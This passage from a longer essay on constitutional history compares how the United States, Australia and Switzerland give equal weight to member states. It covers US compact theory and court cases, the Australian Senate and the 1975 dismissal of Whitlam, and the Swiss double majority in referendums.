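Later authorities mostly defended the first premise. In *McCulloch v. Maryland* (1819), the Supreme Court had to decide whether Maryland could tax a bank that Congress had created. Maryland's lawyers argued that the Constitution was a compact between states. Chief Justice John Marshall replied that the people had approved it in conventions. They had met state by state, he said, but "where else should they have assembled?" Daniel Webster of Massachusetts made the same case against Robert Hayne of South Carolina in the Senate in 1830, calling the government "made for the people, made by the people, and answerable to the people". Abraham Lincoln told Congress in July 1861 that the Union was older than any of the states and had created them as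 states. Calhoun's *Discourse on the Constitution and Government* had argued the reverse, that the states came first and created the Union.

After the Civil War, in *Texas v. White* (1869), the Supreme Court ruled that Texas had never legally left the Union. Chief Justice Salmon Chase wrote that the Constitution looks to "an indestructible Union, composed of indestructible States". The words "indestructible States" give the states a more secure place than Wilson's argument would. Chase also allowed that a state might leave with "consent of the States", which is how a compact theorist would put it.

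The majority in *Thornton* reasoned that Arkansas could not have reserved a power over Congress, because no state had held such a power before the Constitution created Congress. Justice John Paul Stevens wrote that members are elected in separate states but then become "servants of the people of the United States". He noted that the national treasury pays them and that each house judges its own members' qualifications. Justice Anthony Kennedy, who supplied the fifth vote, took a middle position. He wrote that the framers had "split the atom of sovereignty", so that each American belongs to two political communities, one state and one national.

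Kennedy and Thomas both quoted Marshall's passage about the conventions but drew opposite conclusions from it. Thomas argued that Marshall was contrasting the people with the state governments, a contrast that leaves open whether there was one people or thirteen. That is a fair reading, although Marshall went on to call the Union "emphatically, and truly, a government of the people". The law professor Kathleen Sullivan, whom *The Term Limits Dissent* cites, thought the two main opinions ended in an intellectual standoff. Neither side questioned the Senate's equal seats. Of the national theorists discussed here, only Wilson used the theory to attack equal seats.

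### Madison's five tests

Opponents of the Constitution complained that it replaced a federal government, which then meant a league of sovereign states, with a national one. In *Federalist 39*, published in January 1788, Madison suggested that the dispute was framed too simply and answered by examining five features of the plan separately.

| Feature | Madison's verdict | His reason |
|---|---|---|
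| Foundation | Federal | The people of each state ratify separately, and only for themselves |
| Source of ordinary powers | Mixed | The House represents people, the Senate represents equal states, and the choice of a president combines the two |
| Operation | National | Most laws act on individuals, not on states |
| Extent of powers | Federal | Congress has only listed powers, and the states keep the rest |
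| Amendment | Neither | It takes more than a national majority but less than every state |

Madison was campaigning for ratification and had reason to reassure people who feared a national government. Still, his first two verdicts expose a gap in both arguments. He thought the Constitution's foundation was entirely federal but the House it created was national. If separate states can agree to a house based on population, a compact between states does not require equal votes. By the same reasoning, a single people could choose to give its parts equal votes in one house.

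His last test also shows how unusual the Article V guarantee is. He wrote that a wholly federal constitution would need every state's agreement to any change. The Convention kept a version of that rule only for equal Senate votes, which a state cannot lose without its consent. On this subject, a state's position is still much like that of a country under a treaty.

### Parties who have died

Nobody who ratified the Constitution is alive, and it is not obvious why their agreement should bind anyone now. In a letter to Madison in September 1789, Jefferson argued that the earth belongs to the living, and calculated from life expectancy tables that every constitution should expire after nineteen years. Madison replied that the living inherit both benefits and obligations from the dead, and that people who go on living under a law without objecting have tacitly accepted it.

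A compact theorist can also say that the parties were states, which still exist. Governments honor their predecessors' debts and treaties, and few people think either lapses with each generation. But that reply depends on states having claims of their own against living people, which Wilson denied. Tacit acceptance is weak evidence here too, because people's silence about a rule they have almost no way to change doesn't show that they agree with it. Amending other clauses requires the approval of three-quarters of the states, while changing equal Senate votes requires the consent of every state that would lose by the change.

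Reliance is a better reply because it concerns people now alive. In return for their place in the union, states gave up the power to tax imports, issue money and make treaties, and after *Texas v. White* they could not leave unilaterally. Residents, businesses and governments have since planned on the assumption that the terms would hold. If the other states dropped one of those terms but kept everything they had received for it, the smaller states could reasonably complain.

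The strength of an argument from reliance depends on what people would actually lose if the rule changed. Reliance may support a slow transition or compensation in some other form, but it doesn't obviously support keeping a rule forever. It also can't justify an unjust term. Slaveholders had relied on the Constitution's protections for slavery, and the Thirteenth Amendment ended slavery in 1865 without compensating them. If equal seats seriously wrong the residents of large states, reliance alone can't justify the rule to them.

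National theory also has difficulty relying on the consent of people now dead, because the "people" who ratified the Constitution in 1787 and 1788 excluded nearly all women and everyone who was enslaved. National theorists therefore have to rely on later generations' acceptance as well.

### Promises made under threat

The small states got equal seats partly by threatening to stay out. In contract law, a person can usually escape a promise if the other side obtained it by a wrongful threat that left no reasonable alternative. Refusing to sign is not normally wrongful, since anyone may turn down a deal. Bedford's talk of finding a foreign ally was closer to a wrongful threat, but he took it back.

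Whether the refusal was legitimate depends partly on which theory is true. If the states were independent, New Jersey was as free to decline the Constitution as any country is to decline a treaty. If Americans were already one people, New Jersey was a small part of a nation threatening to break it up unless it got extra votes. A compact theorist can add that the Articles of Confederation already gave the small states a legal right to equal votes.

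The large states also had time to reconsider. Their own conventions debated the finished Constitution for weeks and ratified it, which in contract law would usually make a promise binding even if it began under pressure. Small states came under pressure too. In May 1790 the new Senate passed a bill to cut off trade with Rhode Island, the last holdout of the thirteen, and Rhode Island ratified later that month.

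All this makes the promise binding but not necessarily fair, because terms that reflect how much each side needed a deal are poor evidence of what each side deserved.

### States that the union created

Compact theory's biggest difficulty is that only thirteen of the fifty states founded the union. Vermont and Texas governed themselves as independent republics before they joined. Most of the others began as territories on land the United States already held, and Congress drew their boundaries and decided when to admit them. Kentucky's legislature insisted that each state had joined "as a state", although Kentucky itself had been part of Virginia until 1792.

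The usual reply is the equal footing doctrine, under which a new state enters the union with the same political standing as the original ones. The delegates in Philadelphia refused to cap the new states' representation, but they also struck out a draft clause promising to admit them on equal terms. The doctrine came instead from the Northwest Ordinance of 1787, which made that promise to the territories north of the Ohio River, and from Congress's later acts of admission. The Supreme Court enforced it in *Coyle v. Smith* (1911). Congress had admitted Oklahoma on condition that it keep its capital at Guthrie until 1913, but the state moved the capital to Oklahoma City before then. The Court upheld the move because Congress could not use admission to make one state less self-governing than the rest.

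A compact of states can admit new members as equals, just as countries often join a treaty that others wrote and become full parties by accepting its terms. The US Constitution gives two senators to "each State", with no exception for states admitted later. But a territory could not realistically choose independence, and Congress decided how many new states there would be. In 1889 it divided Dakota Territory into two states, which gave the same land four senators instead of two. Equal votes for such states follow from the union's membership rules and cannot also rest on independence before the union. Australia avoids this difficulty by guaranteeing equal seats only to its Original States.

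### Why Alabama could not copy the Senate

In the 1960s, Alabama tested whether a state legislature could create equal counties, as Congress could create equal states. The legislature had not redrawn its districts for about sixty years, and voters in the growing cities sued. One replacement it offered was a constitutional amendment giving each of the 67 counties one state senator, whatever its population. Under the same plan, counties with about 43% of the people could have elected a majority of the lower house.

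In *Reynolds v. Sims* (1964), the U.S. Supreme Court held that the Fourteenth Amendment's guarantee of equal protection requires states to base both houses of their legislatures on population. The Court rejected the comparison with Congress as "inapposite and irrelevant". The federal Senate came from a bargain among formerly independent states, without which the Constitutional Convention might have failed. Alabama's counties had never been sovereign and had made no such bargain; the state had created them to help carry out its work. Chief Justice Earl Warren added that 36 states had begun with constitutions basing both houses wholly or mainly on population, so the comparison with Congress often looked like an excuse invented afterwards.

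Warren conceded that almost three-quarters of the states had never been independently sovereign either, but said, with little explanation, that this did not affect the result. A better distinction is that a state may merge or abolish its counties, subject to its own constitution, while Congress cannot abolish Wyoming or take away its powers of self-government, even though it created Wyoming Territory and drew its borders. This distinction applies to Wyoming as much as to Delaware because it does not depend on who was sovereign in 1787. It gives a reason to represent states as states, though not necessarily to represent them equally.

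The U.S. Supreme Court struck down the legislative districts of six states that day. One was Colorado, whose voters had approved a state senate that favoured rural areas. In the Colorado case, the Court held that neither geography nor history could justify the unequal representation, and that the voters' power to change the scheme by referendum did not make it constitutional. So even a majority of a state's voters may not choose unequal representation in their own legislature. The federal Senate is exempt because the Constitution establishes it.

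### Equal seats for one people's own reasons

A national theorist can also support equal seats, since a single people might want them for its own purposes, such as dispersing power. Calhoun's figures support this argument as well as his own, because they show that a law needs broader support when it must pass two differently constituted houses. Madison made a similar point in *Federalist 62*, writing that no law could pass without a majority of the people and then a majority of the states. He admitted that this check might sometimes do harm as well as good. In *Reynolds* the Court was less hopeful about state legislatures and expected that a house not based on population would more often let a minority frustrate the majority.

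The other purpose is to protect minorities. People in a small state may depend on one port, crop or river that a national majority has no reason to think about, as Ellsworth argued of ports. Extra seats give them something to bargain with. But the protection depends on where a minority lives. A group that filled the ten smallest states would control twenty of the hundred Senate seats with about 3% of the population, while a group that made up a tenth of every state would control none. Equal seats would only reduce the voting share of a minority concentrated in California.

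Neither purpose requires equal seats. Pinckney's scale of one to five senators per state would also have dispersed power and given small states extra weight. Neither purpose requires an upper chamber that represents units, either. A people could make laws harder to pass by requiring larger majorities, or protect particular minorities through a bill of rights that courts enforce. Someone who defends equal seats on national grounds has to show that equal seats work better than these alternatives, and give them up if they don't.

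This makes permanence hard to justify. Madison wrote that under a wholly national constitution, a majority of the people could change the government at any time. A national theorist might answer that a people can sensibly bind itself in advance, because a majority that wants to exploit a minority will probably also want to remove the minority's protection. That is a good reason to make equal seats hard to abolish, but a weaker reason to give each small state a veto over abolishing them, since those who gain most from the protection would help decide whether it is still needed.

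## Equal states under cabinet government: the Australian Senate

Six British colonies formed the Commonwealth of Australia in 1901, and each became a state with six senators, although New South Wales had nearly eight times as many people as Tasmania. The colonies borrowed equal seats from the United States, where a president serves a fixed term and stays in office if the Senate rejects a budget. But they kept responsible government, the British system in which a prime minister and cabinet hold office only while a majority of the lower house supports them. The cabinet also needs parliament to approve its spending, which is called granting supply, and a government that loses supply normally resigns or calls an election. An upper chamber that could refuse supply might therefore bring down a government that the lower house still supported.

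The politicians who drafted the constitution saw this problem. Richard Baker of South Australia held that a federation needs two houses of roughly equal power, while responsible government needs one house that prevails over the other. Henry Higgins of Victoria called the two "perfectly irreconcilable". The Parliament of Australia's *Original intent and expectations*, which quotes both speeches, describes two remedies that Baker and Samuel Griffith of Queensland devised. Under one, the Senate would have approved each new ministry at the first sitting of parliament, with no power to withdraw its support later. Under the other, both houses together would have elected a ministry for a fixed term. Either would have given the states a part in choosing the government, in addition to the Senate's veto over laws, but the delegates adopted neither.

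### Equal seats and money bills

Delegates from the six colonies and New Zealand wrote a draft constitution in Sydney in 1891, but the colonies did not act on it. A second convention met in Adelaide, Sydney and Melbourne in 1897 and 1898. Voters elected most of its members. Dermody notes in *The 1897 Federal Convention Election* that Western Australia's parliament chose its delegates and that Queensland sent none.

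About two-thirds of Australians lived in New South Wales and Victoria, and the Parliament of Australia's *Origins of the Senate* says the smaller colonies worried that those two would dominate a federal parliament. In 1891 Griffith set out their minimum terms, saying that the house representing the states must have an absolute veto over "anything that the majority of the states think ought not to be adopted".

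The larger colonies mostly accepted equal seats. When some delegates proposed in 1897 that each state have at least three senators, with more for larger populations, Isaac Isaacs of Victoria warned that the smaller colonies would not join on those terms. He preferred to limit the Senate's powers so that it could not dominate the large states. The harder argument was therefore about the Senate's financial powers. Joseph Carruthers of New South Wales said it would be intolerable for the two and a half million people of the large colonies to pay most of the federation's costs while a minority controlled its finances. Frederick Holder of South Australia replied the next day that a Senate without power over money would be "an absolutely worthless body".

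Section 53, reproduced in the Parliament of Australia's *Powers of the Parliament*, contains their compromise. Bills to raise taxes or spend money must begin in the House of Representatives. The Senate cannot amend tax bills or the bills that pay for the government's ordinary annual services, but it can ask the House to change them, and it can reject them. Sections 54 and 55 keep unrelated measures out of these bills, so the House cannot use them to get other laws past the Senate unamended.

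New South Wales and Victoria had conceded a full veto to the Senate, and the smaller colonies had given up the power to amend money bills. The smaller colonies gave up less than it seems, because a determined Senate can refuse to pass a budget until the House makes the changes it requests. Griffith thought the power to reject was much more dangerous than the power to amend. Baker compared a Senate that could only reject money bills to a fort with "only one big gun", which its occupants would hardly dare to fire.

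Edmund Barton of New South Wales, later the first prime minister, argued that the arrangement would make senators take responsibility. If they could amend a budget and insist on their amendments, the House might have to kill its own bill, whereas senators who could only request changes would have to kill it themselves and answer for it.

The delegates knew that an upper house might refuse supply. Victoria's had done so four times between 1865 and 1877, and on the first occasion the premier told public servants that he could not pay them. Even so, most delegates seem to have considered it almost unthinkable that a federal Senate would do the same. Patrick Glynn of South Australia said that blocking supply would open the way to revolution, and he expected the fear of revolution to deter the Senate.

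### Settling deadlocks

Since the Senate could reject any bill, the delegates needed a way to end disputes between the houses. They spent six days on the question in Sydney in 1897. The smaller colonies refused to let a national referendum decide, because voters in New South Wales and Victoria would control the result. The final procedure, in section 57, has four steps:

1. The House passes a bill, and the Senate rejects it, fails to pass it, or makes amendments that the House will not accept.
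2. At least three months later, the same thing happens again.
3. The governor-general, who represents the monarch, may dissolve both houses and so put every seat up for election. This is called a double dissolution, and it cannot take place in the last six months of the House's term.
4. If the new houses still disagree about the bill, the governor-general may call a joint sitting, in which members and senators vote together. The bill passes if an absolute majority of them all supports it.

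The majority required in the last step determined whether the two largest states could win alone. The first House had 75 members, 49 of them from New South Wales and Victoria. With their twelve senators, those two states had 61 of the 111 votes in a joint sitting. The convention's final draft required three-fifths, which is 67 votes if everyone attends, so they could not have won alone. That draft failed to get enough votes in a New South Wales referendum, and in January 1899 the six premiers lowered the requirement to an absolute majority, or 56 votes. The two large states could now override the other four if their members voted together and were willing to face an election first. The political scientist Scott Bennett called section 57 "a clear victory on points for the larger colonies".

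According to the Parliament of Australia's *The House of Representatives*, section 24 requires the House to have, as nearly as practicable, twice as many members as the Senate. This keeps the chambers' relative numbers in a joint sitting roughly stable. The ratio favours the House, but it also stops a government from enlarging the House alone to reduce the senators' share of the votes. The High Court enforced the requirement in *McKellar v Commonwealth* in 1977. Parliament had changed the formula for House seats to give a state an extra member for any remainder, however small, and the Court held that this broke the two-to-one ratio, according to the Parliament of Australia.

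A Senate majority, then, can delay an ordinary bill that the House is determined to pass until after one election, but cannot block it indefinitely. But if the Senate blocks a budget, the government may run out of money long before the three months in the second step are over. Richard O'Connor of New South Wales proposed sending disputes about supply to a joint sitting without an election, but the other delegates rejected the proposal. The Senate can therefore do more damage by blocking a budget than by blocking other bills, although it has less formal power over budgets.

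### How the constitution protects equal seats

Section 7, reproduced in the Parliament of Australia's *The Senate*, guarantees the "Original States" equal representation and at least six senators each. Parliament may raise the number, and each state now has twelve. Voters have elected senators directly from the beginning, whereas state legislatures still chose American senators in 1901. John Quick of Victoria warned that a Senate with "the sap of popular election in its veins" would be less willing to yield to the House.

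A state that joined later would have no right to equal seats, because Parliament may set the terms of its admission. Parliament can therefore give the founding states the protection against newcomers that Gerry sought in Philadelphia, or it could dilute their share by admitting several new states with twelve senators each. No new state has joined. The Australian Capital Territory and the Northern Territory have two senators each.

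Under section 128, both houses normally have to pass a constitutional amendment by absolute majorities before it goes to a referendum. It then needs a majority of all voters and a majority of voters in at least four of the six states. If the proposal would reduce a state's share of seats in either house, that state's voters must also approve it.

This last rule resembles the guarantee in the American Article V. But the text in the Parliamentary Education Office's *Mode of altering the Constitution* also requires the affected state's consent to changes "in any manner affecting the provisions of the Constitution in relation thereto". This seems to rule out repealing the guarantee first and then reducing the state's representation, a question that Article V leaves open. As in the United States, the chamber's powers have no such protection, so an ordinary double majority could remove the Senate's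 right to reject a budget without changing its equal seats.

If the houses disagree about a constitutional amendment, either may pass it twice, three months apart, and the governor-general may then put it to the voters, so the houses formally have equal rights. The Parliament of Australia's *Constitution alteration* describes two cases in which the governor-general followed ministers' advice. In 1914 he refused the Senate's request to submit six proposals that the House had not passed. In 1974 a later governor-general submitted four House proposals that the Senate had rejected. Ministers answer to the House, so its proposals are much more likely to reach the voters.

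### Referendums lost in the states

Results published by the Australian Electoral Commission include five proposals that won a national majority but failed because too few states approved.

| Year | Proposal | National vote in favour | States in favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1937 | Federal power over aviation | 53.56% | Victoria, Queensland |
| 1946 | Federal power over the marketing of farm and other primary products | 50.57% | New South Wales, Victoria, Western Australia |
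| 1946 | Federal power over terms of employment in industry | 50.30% | New South Wales, Victoria, Western Australia |
| 1977 | Elections for both houses on the same day | 62.22% | New South Wales, Victoria, South Australia |
| 1984 | Senators' terms tied to those of the House | 50.64% | New South Wales, Victoria |

In four of the five cases, the states that voted no were all among the four smaller ones. In the fifth, on aviation, New South Wales also voted no. Tasmania voted no every time. In 1977 Queensland, Western Australia and Tasmania defeated a change that more than three-fifths of Australian voters supported. The Policymaker's *Fixing Australia's constitutional paralysis* treats that day's voting as an example of much that is wrong with section 128.

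However, the state requirement explains only a few of the defeats. Australians have voted on 45 proposed amendments and approved eight. Of the 37 that failed, 32 also lost the national vote, including the 2023 proposal for an Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander Voice. No proposal has won in four states and lost nationally. The requirement may also have deterred governments from proposing amendments that they expected to lose in the smaller states.

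Voters have twice rejected government proposals to weaken the states' position. A 1967 proposal to end the two-to-one link between the houses won 40.25% of the vote, and a 1974 proposal to require majorities in only three states won 47.99%. New South Wales was the only state in favour of either. If the three-state rule had always applied, both of the 1946 proposals in the table and the 1977 one would have passed.

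### Parties instead of states

Most of the delegates who fought over the Senate's powers assumed that senators would vote with their states. But John Macrossan of Queensland told the 1891 convention that senators would vote "as members of parties" and that the large states could stop worrying about an alliance of small ones. Alfred Deakin of Victoria made the same argument in 1897. He said that liberals across the colonies would unite, as would conservatives, and that the houses would clash only when different parties controlled them.

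Macrossan and Deakin seem to have convinced few delegates, but they were right. As early as 1905 the writer H. G. Turner described the Senate as "merely an appendage" of the party that controlled the House. The Labor Party expected its members of parliament to vote together. Its opponents merged and adopted similar discipline, and from 1910 two organised blocs faced each other in both houses. Senators have seldom voted along state lines since then.

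Party discipline changed the effect of the power to refuse supply. Without disciplined parties, senators from several states would have to decide separately that a budget was bad enough to stop the government. An opposition with a disciplined Senate majority can make that decision in a party meeting and, unlike any state, it wants to replace the government. The political scientist Brian Galligan thinks the delegates worried much more about amendments to money bills than about outright rejection because they could imagine senators objecting to an item in a budget, but not a party trying to bring down a government.

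### The crisis of 1975

Gough Whitlam became prime minister in December 1972, when Labor won the House, but Labor held only 26 of the Senate's 60 seats. According to the Parliament of Australia's *The crisis of 1974-75*, the Senate rejected 68 government bills in its first 71 years and 93 in the next three.

In April 1974 the opposition, a coalition of the Liberal and Country parties, moved to delay a spending bill until Whitlam agreed to an election for the House. The Senate had already blocked six other bills twice, so he used those to obtain a double dissolution. Labor kept the House in the May election, but in the Senate it and the coalition won 29 seats each, and others won the remaining two. The Senate blocked the six bills again, and in August the only joint sitting in Australian history passed them.

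Two vacancies then changed the balance in the Senate. Section 15 let a state's parliament fill a seat when a senator died or resigned. Rodan (2025), in *1975*, counts 25 such vacancies between 1951 and 1972. Each time the state chose someone from the departed senator's party, even in the ten cases where the state's government belonged to the other side of politics. But when the Labor senator Lionel Murphy left for the High Court in February 1975, New South Wales replaced him with an independent, Cleaver Bunton. Bert Milliner, a Labor senator from Queensland, died in June. Queensland's conservative government asked Labor for three candidates, but Labor would name only one. The state's parliament appointed Albert Field, a Labor member who detested Whitlam's government.

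On 16 October the Senate voted to put off the budget bills "until the Government agrees to submit itself to the judgment of the people". Field was on leave because of a challenge to his eligibility, and Bunton voted with the government, but the opposition still won 30 to 29. A Labor senator in Milliner's seat would probably have made the vote 30 to 30, and a tied motion in the Senate fails. The opposition could still have stopped the budget, since a tie would also have defeated the bills, but its senators would have had to vote the budget down openly instead of postponing it, and a few Liberals were already uneasy.

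Whitlam refused to call an election for the House. The House declared its confidence in him and passed the budget again, and the Senate deferred it again. On 11 November the governor-general, Sir John Kerr, dismissed Whitlam. Kerr argued that a prime minister who cannot obtain supply must either resign or advise an election, and the chief justice, Sir Garfield Barwick, supported him in writing. Kerr appointed the opposition leader, Malcolm Fraser, as caretaker prime minister, and the Senate passed the budget almost at once.

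The House then voted that it had no confidence in Fraser and asked Kerr to recall Whitlam. Before the Speaker could deliver the message, Kerr dissolved both houses on Fraser's advice. The budget bills had not been through the steps in section 57, so Kerr relied on 21 other bills that had, all of which Fraser's own side had blocked. In the December election his coalition won a solid Senate majority and what was then the largest House majority in Australian history.

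Fraser's government later proposed an amendment to section 15, which passed in 1977 with 73.32% of the vote and a majority in every state. A state's parliament must now replace a departed senator with a member of the same party, if one is available. This stopped state governments from using vacancies to alter the party balance, as two had done. The constitution now recognised that a Senate seat belongs to a party as well as to a state, as Macrossan had predicted. The amendment did not remove the Senate's power to refuse supply.

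### Did the Senate act within its role?

Defenders of the Senate relied mainly on section 53, which gives it equal power with the House over all bills, apart from listed exceptions that do not include rejecting a bill. Griffith had told the 1891 convention that a Senate would stop the government by rejecting the main spending bill. James Odgers, the Senate's chief official, wrote in 1972 that it could refuse supply when circumstances justified it. Whitlam himself had said in 1970 that Labor would vote against tax bills in both houses to "destroy" the government of the day. Defenders added that voters could punish a Senate that misused its power.

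Critics answered that responsible government depends on unwritten rules, including one that forbade the Senate to block supply. The Parliament of Australia, in an account that favours the House's position, says that before 1975 the Senate had never rejected or refused to pass a spending bill. Critics also pointed out that the constitution does not mention the prime minister or cabinet and formally gives all executive power to the governor-general. Nobody thinks he should govern personally, so it seems inconsistent to insist on reading the section about the Senate literally.

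That reply shows that unwritten rules can limit powers in the text, but not that this rule existed. Rodan finds the evidence for it thin. For most of the period after disciplined parties formed, the government controlled the Senate, so the question did not arise. In 1931 an opposition majority threatened to block a Labor government's supply, then dropped the threat after winning a concession. Politicians on both sides changed their principles when their parties moved between government and opposition. Sir Robert Menzies, the Liberal Party's founder, said in 1968 that the Senate would falsify democracy if it reversed policies the House had approved, but in 1975 he supported blocking the budget. The rule about vacancies had been followed much more consistently, and the opposition's plan would have been hard to carry out if New South Wales and Queensland had kept to that rule.

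The Senate therefore had a good legal case. But whether it acted within its role also depends on the purpose of its veto. The smaller colonies had asked for one so that New South Wales and Victoria could not impose measures on them. In 1975 the budget's contents were not in dispute, and no group of states was resisting another. A party used a power the delegates had created for small states to force an election it expected to win. This was possible because the delegates gave the Senate a general veto without limiting the purposes for which senators could use it. *The crisis of 1974-75* concludes that the opposition had the authority to deny supply but should not have done so.

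### A veto without the power to govern

The Senate could not remove Whitlam, appoint Fraser or write a budget of its own. Once it had deferred supply, the dispute could end in only a few ways. Whitlam was waiting for an opposition senator to give in, and Fraser was waiting for Whitlam to call an election. Kerr acted before either happened. The journalist Paul Kelly argues that Kerr acted too soon, because a Senate that delays a budget has obstructed the government but has not withdrawn parliament's confidence from it. In Kelly's view, Kerr should have waited until the money was about to run out and then required an election.

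Under either course, the Senate's veto passed the decision first to an unelected official and then to an electorate that chose the House according to population. Refusing supply therefore makes most sense for a Senate majority that expects to win a national election. A group of small states in conflict with the rest of the country would usually expect to lose one, so the power is least useful to the people it was meant to protect. Those states could still threaten to refuse supply, since a government might make concessions to avoid a shutdown, but a shutdown would also put their own residents' pensions and public services at risk.

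Barton had expected that responsibility for a veto would restrain senators. In 1975, opposition senators blocked supply anyway, and the opposition won the following election in a landslide. The result is weak evidence that voters approved of blocking supply, because Whitlam's government was already unpopular after a series of scandals.

The Senate can still refuse supply, as Region (2025) noted on the fiftieth anniversary of the dismissal, but no opposition has tried it again. Rodan mainly attributes this to oppositions not having enough votes. Proportional representation and the decline of the two large parties have given smaller parties and independents the balance of power in the Senate, so an opposition would now have to persuade several of them to help it bring down the government.

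## A majority of people and a majority of cantons in Switzerland

The Australians borrowed much of their rule for constitutional referendums from Switzerland, where every amendment since 1848 has needed both a majority of voters and a majority of cantons. Small states in America and Australia won equal weight because the others wanted them to join, but the Swiss cantons most in need of protection had just lost a civil war and could not stay out.

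### The settlement of 1848

Before 1848 Switzerland was a league of 22 cantons, governed by a treaty of 1815. Their envoys met in a Diet, where each canton had one vote. By the 1840s Radicals, who wanted a stronger and more secular central government, ruled most of the Protestant cantons. Seven Catholic cantons (Lucerne, Uri, Schwyz, Unterwalden, Zug, Fribourg and Valais) formed a defensive alliance, which its opponents called the Sonderbund, or separate league. In July 1847 a majority of the Diet ordered them to dissolve it. They refused, and in November the Diet's army defeated them in less than four weeks, in a war that killed about a hundred people.

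A committee of the Diet then drafted a constitution. The large cantons wanted a parliament based on population and the small ones wanted to keep their equal votes, so the committee copied the American solution of two houses. In the summer of 1848, cantons with 15½ votes accepted the draft and cantons with 6½ rejected it. Those that rejected it included five of the seven defeated cantons. The Diet declared the constitution in force for every canton, although the treaty of 1815 had no amendment procedure and opponents argued that any change to the treaty needed unanimous consent.

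Compact theory therefore fits Switzerland less well than the United States. North Carolina stayed outside the American union until its own convention ratified the Constitution. Uri and Schwyz became part of the Swiss federation against their will, and the winners gave them equal weight as a concession.

Swissinfo's *Switzerland is not unique in its double majority system* explains the cantonal majority as a reassurance to the Catholic cantons, which expected to have to accept every Radical decision. The seven cantons had about 17% of the population but seven of the 22 cantonal votes, so the rule made it easier for them to form a blocking coalition. They could not block an amendment alone, because that took eleven votes.

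### The Council of States

The constitution gave the cantons two protections. One is an upper chamber, the Council of States, in which each canton has two seats and each half-canton has one, 46 in all. The other house, the National Council, has 200 seats, divided among the cantons in proportion to population. Both houses must approve every law. If they still disagree after three rounds of debate in each house, a conference of thirteen members from each proposes a compromise, and the bill normally fails if either house rejects the compromise. Unlike Australia, Switzerland has no joint sitting in which the larger house could outvote the smaller on a bill.

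The two houses sit together to elect the government, a seven-member Federal Council that serves a fixed four-year term. This is close to one of the schemes that Baker and Griffith could not persuade the Australians to adopt. Parliament cannot dismiss the Federal Council mid-term, so the Council of States can defeat a government bill without causing a crisis like Australia's in 1975.

Members of the Council of States vote as they please, whereas the envoys to the old Diet followed their cantons' instructions. Each canton's voters elect its members, nearly always by majority vote, which favours moderate candidates who can attract supporters of other parties.

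The half-cantons are an exception to equal-unit representation. They come from three cantons that split: Unterwalden in the Middle Ages, Appenzell over religion in 1597, and Basel in 1833, after fighting between the city and the countryside. The two halves of each share the original canton's weight, so the split added no seats or votes, whereas dividing Dakota gave the same land twice as many senators. But when Jura separated from Bern in 1979, it became a full canton with two seats and one vote, which raised the number of cantonal votes from 22 to 23.

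No Swiss canton has the individual guarantee that Delaware and Tasmania have. An ordinary constitutional amendment could change the distribution of seats in the Council of States, so a majority of voters and of cantons could in principle take away a small canton's equal representation without its consent.

### Counting the cantons

The cantonal majority is a separate device that works through referendums. Officials count each ballot twice, once in the national total and once in the canton's total. The result in each canton counts as that canton's vote. The twenty full cantons have one vote each and the six half-cantons have half a vote each, for a total of 23. An amendment needs at least 12 of these votes, so a tie of 11½ each defeats it.

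This double majority is required for constitutional amendments, for joining a supranational community or a collective security organisation, and for some emergency laws. Ordinary laws go to a referendum only if 50,000 voters or eight cantons ask for one within a hundred days, and a majority of voters then decides alone. A small canton therefore has no special weight in a referendum on taxes or pensions unless the proposal would change the constitution.

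Roughly 9% of voters could block an amendment that the other 91% supported, assuming equal turnout. Blocking an amendment takes 11½ cantonal votes. The cantons with the fewest people per vote that together hold that many are Uri, Schwyz, Obwalden, Nidwalden, Glarus, Zug, Solothurn, Basel-City, Schaffhausen, the two Appenzells, Graubünden, Neuchâtel and Jura. They have about 17.5% of the Swiss population, and the amendment would fail if half the voters in each of them rejected it. In the most extreme comparison, according to Swissinfo, a vote in Appenzell Inner Rhodes has 40 times the value of one in Zurich.

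No actual vote has come near this limit, because opinion never divides so neatly along cantonal borders.

### Ten popular majorities that failed

Between 1848 and 2020, the cantons defeated a majority of voters ten times.

| Date | Subject | Proposed by | Voters in favour | Cantonal votes, for and against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 January 1866 | Weights and measures | Parliament | 50.4% | 9½ to 12½ |
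| 13 March 1955 | Price controls to protect tenants and consumers | Popular initiative | 50.2% | 7 to 15 |
| 15 November 1970 | Federal finances | Parliament | 55.4% | 9 to 13 |
| 4 March 1973 | Education | Parliament | 52.8% | 10½ to 11½ |
| 2 March 1975 | Powers to stabilise the economy | Parliament | 52.8% | 11 to 11 |
| 27 February 1983 | Energy policy | Parliament | 50.9% | 11 to 12 |
| 12 June 1994 | Support for culture | Parliament | 51.0% | 11 to 12 |
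| 12 June 1994 | Easier naturalisation for young foreigners | Parliament | 52.8% | 10 to 13 |
| 3 March 2013 | Family policy | Parliament | 54.3% | 10 to 13 |
| 29 November 2020 | Responsible business | Popular initiative | 50.7% | 8½ to 14½ |

The largest majority to fail was the 55.4% of 1970, so the smallest minority that has actually blocked an amendment was 44.6% of voters.

Only two of the ten were popular initiatives, amendments that citizens can put to a vote by collecting 100,000 signatures. Voters have rejected most of the more than 200 initiatives put to them since 1891, so the cantons have rarely had a popular majority to overrule.

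Parliament proposed the other eight, so the Council of States, which represents the cantons, had approved every one of them before most cantons turned them down. The Council and the cantonal majority requirement both give every full canton equal weight, but they evidently do not represent the same opinion. This is probably because senators negotiate and can accept a compromise as part of a wider deal, while voters judge a single text.

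Seven of the eight defeated proposals later passed in some form. Weights and measures became a federal matter in the new constitution of 1874. Voters and cantons accepted a revised financial system in 1971, economic powers in 1978, an energy article in 1990, a culture article within the new constitution of 1999, and an education article in 2006. In 2017 they approved easier naturalisation for a narrower group, the grandchildren of immigrants. Only the family policy article has no successor. The delays ranged from seven months to 33 years, the longest being for the education article.

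Switzerland's voting record gives little support to the view that the cantonal majority protected the losers of 1847. In its first hundred years, the requirement overturned a popular majority only once, in a vote on weights and measures. The Catholic conservatives benefited more from the optional referendum on ordinary laws, introduced in 1874, which gives small cantons no extra weight. They used it to defeat so many Radical laws that the Radicals gave them a seat in the government in 1891. The cantonal majority may still have discouraged parliament from proposing amendments that the Catholic cantons and their allies would have opposed, but the voting record cannot show how often.

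The reverse result, in which most cantons say yes and most voters say no, occurred four times up to 2020:

- In 1910 an initiative for proportional elections to the National Council won 12 of 22 cantonal votes but only 47.5% of voters.
- In 1957 a civil defence article won 14 cantonal votes and 48.1% of voters.
- In 2002 an initiative against abuse of the asylum system won 12½ of 23 cantonal votes and 49.9% of voters, and missed a popular majority by a few thousand ballots.
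- In 2016 an initiative against a tax penalty on married couples won 16½ cantonal votes and 49.2% of voters.

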